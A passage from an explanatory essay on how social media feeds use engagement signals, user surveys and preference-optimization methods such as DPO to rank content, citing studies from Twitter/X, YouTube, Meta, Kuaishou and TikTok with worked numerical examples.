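Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. For hostility to political opponents, the figures were 46% and 38%. The researchers registered these comparisons in advance, which prevented them from picking out favorable results afterwards. They also used the language model GPT-4 to judge the tweets' content, and its judgments differed between the two timelines in the same direction as the readers'.

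In the last two rows, users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, but liked its tweets as a whole slightly more. So the evidence that people reject what engagement selects is limited to politics. Even there, it does not establish that impulse is the cause. The researchers did not record what participants clicked, relying instead on Twitter's own A/B tests, in which people spent more time on the service with the algorithm than without it. Participants may also not have reflected on the twenty or so tweets they rated in a paid survey, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

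Milli and her coauthors then asked what would happen if the answers decided the ranking. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, then kept the ten with the highest scores. The researchers had not registered this exploratory analysis in advance, and nobody used the resulting timeline. Because it was built from people's own ratings, it was bound to do well on them, so the interesting results are those on other measures.

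The timelines based on what readers said they wanted contained less anger, sadness, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side, which readers apparently didn't mind, stayed about the same.

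This is hard to reconcile with the Facebook results, in which ranking by engagement favored the user's own group and ranking by stated preferences did not. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate in a way that racial or religious bias is not. If they are right, giving people more time to think would reduce racial and religious favoritism but not political favoritism.

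### What X has changed since

The audit describes a system that no longer exists. In the code that Twitter published in March 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like 0.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. By January 2026, X had replaced that system with a neural network derived from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and had dropped all hand-built features and most hand-written rules. The January release left out the weights, but a larger one in August 2026 included them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, counts about 60 predicted actions. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5 and copying a post's link has 20, figures that Social Media Today also reports. The weight of a reply has therefore fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times.

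*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers from 715 American users with the posts in their feeds. The questionnaire, which they filled in during September and October 2024, covered 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm promoted were more likely to conflict with them. The conflict appeared chiefly in replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from them. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

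X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with the diagnosis. Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to win attention. X had since given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait about tenfold. In the code that JOPR describes, the boost adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15. Because a feed ranks posts, raising friends' posts pushes down the strangers' posts that people reply to in anger.

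This episode complicates the premise about impulse, because writing a reply takes more thought than most reactions, and someone who writes a careful rebuttal may mean every word. The system was wrong to treat the reply as a request for more similar posts. X addressed the problem by separating replies to friends from replies to strangers, without asking users what they wanted. Some of the gap between what people say and do therefore comes from interpreting behavior too crudely, and a platform can narrow that part by making better use of the behavior it already records.

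### Objections to relying on what people say

People may describe the viewer they would like to be. Someone who asks for documentaries and then watches puppies has perhaps learned something about themselves that the request left out. On Kleinberg's model, the same behavior could equally be a failure of self-control, and the two would look the same in the log. It would help to know how the person feels afterwards, or whether they return to a feed that gave them what they asked for. People may also give answers that make them look good. Agan and her coauthors reply that their participants did not know what the study was about. When they asked 50 participants to guess, none mentioned race. That is a fair defense of their data, but it would not apply to a platform that asks people directly whether they want more serious news.

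Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded, as the previous section showed. The three studies above all measure stated preferences, but one asked how much people wanted to see a post, another whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and the third about values in general. These differences could explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Behavior depends on its setting too. In the film experiment, a faster clock changed which recommendations people took, and clicks shift with the layout of the page. A platform that distrusts survey answers because wording can shift them therefore has the same reason to distrust clicks.

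There is more evidence for the objection that stated preferences would entrench existing views, because the timelines that Milli and her coauthors built removed opponents' tweets. Similar worries apply to feeds that rank posts by a user's declared values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls for ranking feeds this way in experiments with 141 and 250 people, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein, whose team built a similar browser extension, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening possibility, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports the same concern about the extension.

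Milli and her coauthors offer two replies. First, their pool held only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for users to approve. Second, when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the user's own side. This tie-breaking had a large effect because many tweets tied. It also added an aim that users had not stated, reducing hostility. That aim may well be justified, but the justification has to rest on the public's interests as well as the user's.

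The remaining objection is that discarding engagement would lose information that people cannot put into words. Few viewers could explain why one repair lesson holds their attention and another does not, and nobody can ask for a subject they have never heard of. The studies above partly support this. Facebook's News Feed ranking correlated with how much users said they wanted to see each post, and Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

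Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that systems should infer the state of mind behind an action instead of merely predicting the action. Agan and her coauthors propose a practical way to do this with few survey answers. The platform collects both behavior and survey answers for a small sample, trains a model to predict the gap between them for each type of content, and adjusts the ranking of all content by the predicted gap.

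Suppose people in the sample finish 60% of shouting matches but say they want to see only 30% of them, and finish 30% of repair lessons but say they want to see 40%. The platform would subtract 30 points from the predicted chance of finishing any shouting match and add 10 points for any repair lesson. A new shouting match with a 65% chance would score 35, and a new lesson with a 32% chance would score 42. People's answers would change how shouting matches rank against lessons, while behavior would still determine the order within each category.

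The method assumes that the survey answers are unbiased, so if people give answers that make them look good, the ranking of every item would be distorted, including items nobody rated. Agan and colleagues describe another version, in which the platform asks people how much thought they give to different actions rather than what they want to see. It then compares a more automatic action, such as letting a video play, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting, and treats the difference as a sign of impulse. That version could have led X to show people even more posts they disliked, because some of the most deliberate reactions there were arguments with such posts.

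## Predicting survey answers and using them to rank

A platform that ranks videos by what people would say about them needs an answer for every video it might show, but it has almost none. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou attaches a one-question survey to about 0.5% of video views and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore predict the missing answers, just as they predict clicks and shares. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using item-level surveys.

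### How a few thousand answers can affect every feed

The platform asks its question after a random selection of views and weights the answers to correct for response bias. It then trains a small model to predict the answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking score:

score(user, video) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(action i | user, video) + w × P(favorable answer | user, video)

A small model can learn from so little data because it takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs and has to learn only how they relate to survey answers. The main model has already learned to make these predictions for any person and any video from billions of likes, skips and watch times.

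Take the three reels from the first worked example, and suppose the small model is a *logistic regression*. This adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that the weights that best fit the survey answers give

z = −1 + 1 × P(finish) + 12 × P(like) − 30 × P(see less).

| Reel | z | Predicted chance of a favorable answer |
|---|---|---|
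| Puppy learning to swim | −1 + 0.50 + 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.16 | 54% |
| Bicycle repair lesson | −1 + 0.30 + 1.20 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 59% |
| Shouting match in a car park | −1 + 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = −1.00 | 27% |

The surveys were needed to estimate only four numbers, and a few thousand answers are enough for that. The same numbers then give a prediction for everyone, including people who have never seen a survey.

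A model this simple sorts videos by a weighted sum of engagement predictions, as the ranking score already does, so fitting it to survey answers in effect sets new signal weights. It makes the same survey prediction for any two videos with the same engagement predictions, however differently people feel about them. Platforms can reduce this problem by giving the small model other inputs, such as the video's topic.

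Even so, the predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that its models typically reached a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If half of all answers are favorable and a model with that correlation sorts videos into a better half and a worse half, 60% of answers would be favorable in the better half and 40% in the worse half. That is a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video, but it can still improve a feed that chooses videos many times a day. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some subjects than others (their example was cats and politics), so a platform may need extra surveys where its predictions are worst.

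### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube turned to surveys after finding flaws in two behavioral signals, clicks and watch time. In 2011, its engineers realized that people were clicking on videos that promised tennis highlights but showed someone in a bedroom talking about the match. They added watch time to the system in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%, according to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Its author, vice president of engineering Cristos Goodrow, concedes that watch time is flawed too, giving the example of late nights spent watching random videos instead of learning a language.

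In January 2017, YouTube began to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched, as Reuters reported in *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017). The company was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version, users rated a video from the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube also put less emphasis on thumbs up and thumbs down, which people press for varying reasons.

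*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system for a large video platform that has to balance several competing objectives. Cunningham and colleagues identify the platform as YouTube and explain that some of the objectives concern satisfaction, with a neural network predicting survey answers. By 2021, the survey asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and YouTube counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If someone spends 20 minutes on videos they would give four stars and 40 minutes on videos they would give three, the valued watchtime is 20 minutes. Engineers keep some survey answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions against. YouTube's help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals.

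However, users can be satisfied with videos that are false. If a user names a video claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the week's best, the system will recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow told Reuters that YouTube would love the survey to push such videos down, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". YouTube therefore uses separate models, trained on the judgments of human evaluators, whose output can override the satisfaction signals. The survey also did not replace the company's main aim, which Reuters still described in 2017 as maximizing viewing time.

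### Learning from Show More and Show Less

Feedback from Facebook's Show More and Show Less buttons, launched in October 2022, was also scarce. Someone might press one of the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. According to Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), the company wanted the presses to also improve the feeds of people who had never used the buttons.

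Its solution was to train a two-tower model to predict likes and shares, which are plentiful, and then fine-tune it on presses of Show More and Show Less, which are scarce. The model could learn from likes what posts are about and who tends to enjoy them, so it needed the presses only to learn how wanting more of something differs from liking it. For example, some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have had enough of the subject.

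Engineers also had to decide how to treat views where people pressed neither Show More nor Show Less. Training for feeds usually treats these as negatives. Suppose people press Show More on 6 out of 10,000 views and Show Less on 4. If the views without a press counted as negatives, the model would learn that the chance of Show More is 0.06%, which is too small to affect the ranking. Meta instead trained the model only on the presses, with Show More as positive and Show Less as negative. The model then predicts how likely a person is to choose Show More if they press one of the two buttons, which averages 60% in this example.

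That makes the signal usable, but it means the model learns only from people who press the buttons. A random survey at least asks other people too. A press is also harder to interpret than a survey answer. In Meta's example, pressing Show Less on a cousin's post about a new convertible could mean the user wants fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. When Meta extended the buttons to Reels in 2023, it also gave them a limited direct effect on ranking. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) explains that a press temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of the reel and others like it.

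### Meta's User True Interest Survey

In January 2026, Meta described a model for Facebook Reels that learns from survey answers. Every day, the company randomly selects a share of viewing sessions and asks a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Its researchers had found that a match depends on the sound, production style, mood and viewer's reason for watching, as well as the topic. For example, a keen cyclist may still reject a bike repair lesson with a grating soundtrack.

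The User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model is a light layer on top of the main ranking model. Its inputs are the main model's predictions and new features that describe the user's behavior, the content and signs of interest. Meta weights the survey answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and reduces the five grades to two to simplify the model and remove some noise. The output is a single probability, which Meta describes as the chance that a person is satisfied with a video. However, the survey asked about interests, and someone can find a video badly made even if it covers a favorite subject.

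Meta uses this probability both to rank videos and to retrieve them. In the final ranking, it is one input to the score, giving a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and lowering those with little. For retrieval, Meta uses the predictions to rebuild its profile of each person's interests, and trains retrieval models to match the predictions. If the survey affected only the final ranking, it could only reorder videos already retrieved based on engagement, and a video on an obscure hobby might never be among them.

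Meta tested the model offline by comparing its predictions with survey answers. It tested an earlier heuristic for inferring people's interests the same way.

| Measure | Meaning | Earlier heuristic | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that people called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of the matches people reported that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

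These figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match, or roughly 393 out of every 1,000. Per 1,000 answers, the heuristic predicted 369 matches, 178 of them correctly, while the UTIS model predicted 411, 260 of them correctly. The heuristic was a weak baseline, since a rule that never predicted a match would have been correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristic.

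The 48.3% is the precision of the heuristic, and the figure above 70% is the accuracy of the new model. Social Media Today misread them, reporting that Meta's recommendation systems had achieved only 48.3% alignment with users' true interests before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. Neither figure is the share of recommended videos that suited people. The closest figure to that share is the 39%, which would change if Meta drew the line between a match and a mismatch at a different point on the scale.

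Meta then ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, more high-quality niche videos, and fewer generic popular ones. The shift toward niche videos makes sense, since a clip that nearly everyone half-watches can do well on predicted watch time without closely matching anyone's interests. The size of the rise in engagement is more surprising. Meta's engineering post gives no margin of error for it and no length for the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise would last.

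### Asking people whether they will come back

A video that matches someone's interests may not bring them back the next day. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in the Meta paper *Retentive Relevance*, compared three survey questions to see which one's answers best predicted whether users would return. They asked each question of separate samples of video feed users in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

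| Name | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | Whether the person was likely to come back to the platform for similar posts | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

Of the three survey questions, the UTIS model learns from Interest Matching. Each question had five possible answers. The survey appeared at random after recommended videos, whether the person had watched, reacted or skipped, so that it would also cover videos people did not want. Before the survey, the researchers interviewed eight people to check that they understood the question about returning, and most could reliably distinguish it from the other two.

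For each question, the researchers then trained two models to predict whether a person would return the next day, one with the survey answer as an input and one without it. A return meant watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Both models also used the person's previous 28 days of activity, what they had done that day, how they had reacted to the video, and some demographic facts.

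The results below give accuracy and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person who returned higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. "Low-signal" users are those with little recorded activity.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
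|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant improvement. Among low-signal users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

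It is less clear that the video makes people return. People who open an app every morning may well say they are very likely to return, whatever they have just seen. For active users, the past 28 days of data already give the model a record of this habit. When people have little recorded activity, their answers may add information about their plans in general, but a feed can't use that to choose between two videos for the same person. The comparison therefore shows that the question is good at identifying people who will return. Only an experiment that changes the ranking can test whether it also identifies videos that make them return.

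### The boost and demotion formulas

To run such an experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict, for any user and video, whether the person would say they were likely to come back for more. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as yes, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no. They left out neutral answers, which had made the model worse at separating the two groups. The inputs included the platform's existing predictions of engagement, facts about the content, and signs of negative feedback. With p for the predicted probability, the new score is

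final score = base score + boost + demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = −β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0.

The constants α and β set the strength of the two adjustments. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.5, and the three reels have the following base scores and predictions.

| Reel | Base score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting match in a car park | 0.66 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.57 |
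| Puppy learning to swim | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.65 |

The lesson and the shouting match swap places, so the lesson now ranks first and the shouting match last. The puppy keeps its score because the prediction for it is too uncertain to act on.

The boost is a fixed step, so a video with p = 0.77 gains as much as one with p = 0.99, and a video with p = 0.75 gains nothing. The demotion starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, up to 0.19 in this example. The researchers chose the thresholds by how often the predictions beyond them were correct, requiring 80% precision for a boost but only 60% for a demotion. At 60% precision, about two in five of the demoted videos would be ones people said they would come back for, again leaving out neutral answers.

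The experiment lasted 14 days. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could plausibly have moved each result.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
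| Negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The paper labels these changes as percentages in its table heading but as percentage points in the caption and text. If people like 3% of videos, a rise of 0.169% takes the rate to 3.005%, while a rise of 0.169 percentage points takes it to 3.169%. Percentages are the more plausible reading because sessions per user is a count, which cannot rise by percentage points, and a signal that people give on well under 1% of views cannot fall by 2.6 points.

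Read as percentages, the results show a very small gain in retention, about one extra session for every 3,300, and the low end of its interval is close to zero. The drop in complaints is much larger and more certain. But the prediction model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so the new ranking may have worked partly by demoting videos that people were likely to reject anyway. The paper doesn't report the same experiment for models trained on the other two questions, which would be needed to find out how much the wording contributed. Interest Matching might have done well in that experiment, because although it failed to predict the next day's return in this study, Meta reports that the UTIS model, trained on the same question, improved retention.

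### How the question shapes the feed

At TikTok, Yu and colleagues trained a single model on answers to several survey questions, with a separate output for each kind of answer. In one survey, people say whether they liked a video. In another, they say whether it is suitable for the platform and, if not, why, with reasons such as sexual, violent, hateful or uninteresting content. Each output has its own weight in the ranking score, so engineers can rank sexually suggestive videos lower without lowering those that people find dull. A single satisfaction question would have combined the two complaints.

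After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The survey had asked about these kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues could also have used their predictions to promote the videos people liked most, since TikTok had found that the share of "like" answers closely tracked the number of daily users. Whether a feed is ranked to reduce harm or to promote what people like depends on both the survey question and the weights.

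The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", with "uncertain" as a third option, but only after someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that people have seen enough to judge. The answers therefore exclude videos people left right away, which Meta's survey of skipped videos does cover. A model trained on Kuaishou's answers can learn which videos disappoint people who stay, but it must rely on behavior to learn about the videos people leave right away.

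Li and colleagues at Kuaishou also differ from Meta in how they combine survey answers with behavior. They argue that if one network learns from both, the behavior will overwhelm the few answers. They therefore train a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, along with a separate part of the network that predicts satisfaction. This training cannot directly change the main model's parameters. An extra training objective, adapted from a language-model method called direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of videos with better and worse survey answers to move the main model's ranking closer to the answers. The live feed uses only the main model's score, which the answers have partly shaped through this objective.

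In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of Kuaishou's app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both parts, so asking about satisfaction evidently did not reduce engagement, at least over that week.

The two companies also defend their surveys with opposite evidence. Li and colleagues report that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less with videos they call dissatisfying, and take this as a sign that the answers are reliable. Bakhshi and colleagues report that their survey answers have little in common with likes, shares and other engagement, and take this as a sign that the survey adds something new. A useful survey needs both some agreement with behavior and some new information. Answers that only repeated what behavior shows would not justify interrupting people,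 but random taps would also have little in common with behavior. Meta's survey answers predicted who came back, which rules out random taps.

### Whose interest does returning serve?

A question about returning may measure what the user wants, because in the model by Kleinberg and his coauthors, coming back is a considered decision rather than an impulse. Someone who says they would come back for more repair lessons has probably found them useful. The fall in reports and "not interested" presses also suggests that the new ranking showed people fewer videos they disliked.

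But the answer is a forecast, and people can forecast things they do not want. A man who spends most evenings watching videos of car-park fights can truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing he would stop. When watching has become a habit, returning is weaker evidence that a visit was worthwhile. The question can also undervalue a video that fully solves the viewer's problem. A viewer who learns to fix their brakes from one lesson has no reason to return for more like it, so the platform would benefit more from a lesson that left out the last step.

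The researchers worded their question to predict retention and judged it by how well it did. Worth Your Time failed by that measure, but Facebook had found that it could improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political content partly by predicted answers to "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

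Bakhshi and colleagues narrowed their claims between the 2025 preprint and the published version. In the preprint, they said the survey answers captured longer-term intentions and suggested that the method would help align AI systems with users' long-term interests. In the published version, they acknowledge that their evidence, which is limited to next-day returns and a 14-day experiment, does not establish longer-term value to users. They still argue that the method naturally aligns user experience with the platform's growth. Their ethics checklist states that they discuss the risk of optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being, but the discussion section does not address it.

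A platform could separate the two interests by asking some people how likely they are to return and others whether they would be glad if they did. It could rank by either answer where the two agree, but where they diverge, as they might for car-park fights, ranking by likelihood of return would serve the platform against the user's interests. Companies have little commercial reason to look for such cases. Participants in the workshop said that some of their survey models tracked long-term retention and others did not, depending on the wording and on how they defined retention. If a company keeps only the questions that track retention, its users can influence the ranking only when what they want also helps the company grow.

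## Fine-tuning language-model recommenders on user preferences

A platform can add a predicted survey answer to the sum that makes up a ranking score. Some newer recommenders are language models that generate the next item without such a sum, so engineers change what they recommend by training them further. Researchers have adapted the methods that train chat assistants on people's choices between two answers. These methods work less reliably when the "answers" are films, toys and videos that a person may never have seen.

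### Recommending by generating the next item

Engineers write a person's history into a prompt, one item per line ("Toy Story | Rating: 4"), and ask the model to name the film the person will want next. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a title gives the probability of the whole title, which serves as the item's score. Some systems use short codes instead of titles, such as Kuaishou's model, which represents each video with three codes.

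A general-purpose language model is bad at predicting what people will choose. Ouyang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?*, gave Meta's language model Llama 3 a list of 20 films and asked which one a person would watch next and rate highly. It was right 9% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. In 26% of cases, its answer was not on the list or broke the required format. After *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce people's past choices, it was right 25% of the time and almost always gave a usable answer.

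This kind of imitation minimizes −log π(chosen item | history), where π is the probability the model assigns. The formula has no term for rejected items. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, point out that these items appear only in the prompt, so the model learns little about what separates them from the chosen one. Raising the chosen item's probability does lower the others', since probabilities must add up to 1, but the formula doesn't distinguish between items the person hated, found passable or never saw.

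### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, adds the missing comparison by training on *preference pairs*, each made of two outputs for the same situation, with one marked as preferred. Here the situation x is a person's viewing history, the chosen item c is the bicycle repair lesson and the rejected item d is the shouting match. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation in three steps.

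The starting point is a model of how people choose between two things. Suppose each item has a hidden reward R that measures how well it suits the person. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians, says that

P(c preferred to d | x) = σ(R(x, c) − R(x, d)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If c's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%.

The older way to use this model was to train a separate reward model on the pairs and then adjust the recommender to maximize

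expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from those of a frozen copy of the model, the *reference model* π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution π* multiplies each reference probability by e^(R/β) and rescales so that the results add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

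R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

An item's reward is thus β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability, plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the situation x. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over everything the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the Z(x) term is the same in both, so it cancels.

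The last step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, and takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)] − β log [π(d | x) / π_ref(d | x)] ).

No separate reward model is left. Training needs only the probabilities that two versions of the recommender give to two items.

Suppose the reference model gives the repair lesson a probability of 0.10 and the shouting match 0.20. With β set to 1, the loss simplifies to −log [a/(a + b)], where a and b are the two items' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities.

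| | Lesson (chosen) | Shouting match (rejected) | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.288 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.288 |

The first outcome is the desired one. In the second, the model has become half as likely to recommend the lesson, but the loss is the same because DPO constrains only the relative change, and a is three times b in both rows. In the second outcome, the two videos have together lost about 0.22 of probability to other videos, which the person may not want.

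One safeguard is to keep training the model to imitate past choices during preference training, which helps keep the chosen item's probability from falling. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this with a different kind of preference training to keep the model stable. Zhu and colleagues found that too small a value of β let the model drift too far from a good reference, while too large a value kept it from learning much from the preferences.

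### Comparing one choice with several alternatives

A chat assistant's developers usually have two answers to compare. A recommender's developers have one item the person chose and thousands they did not. S-DPO, a variant from 2024, compares the chosen item with several others at once:

loss = −log [ aᵝ / (aᵝ + b₁ᵝ + b₂ᵝ + …) ].

With a single rejected item, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose β is 1, the lesson's ratio a is 1.5, and three rejected videos have ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The fraction is 1.5/4.5, and the loss is 1.10. Training pushes each rejected video down in proportion to its ratio, so the third is pushed down four times as strongly as each of the others. The correction therefore applies mainly to videos that training has so far mistakenly made more likely.

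In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, S-DPO improved on ordinary DPO only modestly with Llama 3. The share of correct picks rose from 28.1% to 29.0% for films and from 44.1% to 47.0% for beers, and did not change for music. With Qwen, the share for beers rose more, from 26.0% to 32.5%. S-DPO adds more comparisons, but each still records only that the user preferred one item to another, not by how much.

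### Strength of liking and recency

Ouyang and colleagues first tested whether a model benefits from data on what people disliked. They fine-tuned Llama 3 by imitation on film and book histories, with and without the disliked items, and with and without ratings. Adding disliked items without ratings made the model worse, since it could not distinguish a film the person hated from any other film they had watched. Adding them with ratings gave the best results of the four versions.

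Their method, RecPO, carries the ratings into preference training. It requires the chosen item's reward to exceed the rejected item's by a margin γ:

P(c preferred to d | x) = σ(R(x, c) − R(x, d) − γ), with γ = λ × (s_c / √t_c) / (s_d / √t_d).

Here s is the strength of liking, such as a star rating, t is the distance in time from the moment of the recommendation, and λ, usually 2, sets the size of the margin. Suppose someone gave five stars to the next film they watched, at distance 1. If they gave two stars to a film at distance 4, the margin is 2 × 5/1 = 10. If they gave that film four stars, the margin is 2 × 5/2 = 5. The model must therefore separate a favorite from a disappointment more widely than from another good film. (The paper prints its final loss with the opposite sign for the margin, which would weaken the push for clear preferences. The formula above follows the preference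 model from which that loss is derived.)

The researchers tested RecPO on five public datasets. The Steam and LastFM datasets had no ratings, so they used hours played for Steam games and number of plays for LastFM music. The table shows how often each method picked the right item from 20. The first column gives the best result from three small conventional recommenders, and the other columns give results for methods using Llama 3.

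| Dataset | Conventional | Imitation | DPO | S-DPO | RecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 27.1% | 24.8% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 34.5% |
| Amazon Books | 15.6% | 44.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| BeerAdvocate (beers) | 38.0% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 57.7% |
| Steam (games) | 45.9% | 31.2% | 33.4% | 35.9% | 46.7% |
| LastFM (music) | 67.2% | 50.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 68.3% |

With Llama 3, RecPO did best on every dataset, but on Steam and LastFM it beat a far smaller conventional model by only about one percentage point. With Qwen, it did worse than the conventional models on both. Its advantage is clearest where people had stated how much they liked items. Hours played are a cruder measure of preference, since someone may leave a dull game running or finish a great one in an evening.

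Strength of liking also contributed more than recency. Without recency in the margin, RecPO kept between 57% and 81% of its gain over S-DPO on four of the datasets. On BeerAdvocate it picked the right beer more often without recency, though it also gave more unusable answers.

### Several liked items at once

A person who loved four films has shown that they prefer all four to the rest, but not which of the four they like best. Ordinary DPO has to break this feedback into pairs. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Netflix, wanted to train on the whole group without ranking the films within it.

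The exact method adds up the probability of every ordering that puts the liked items first. Ten liked items can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and even with a mathematical shortcut, each additional liked item doubles the computation. Mult-DPO calculates something simpler, which is the probability of drawing every liked item exactly once when drawing as many items as there are liked ones and putting each back after drawing it.

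Suppose two liked films have weights of 3 and 2 and an unseen film has a weight of 1, where an item's weight is its probability ratio raised to the power β. The exact chance that both liked films come first is

(3/6 × 2/3) + (2/6 × 3/4) = 58%.

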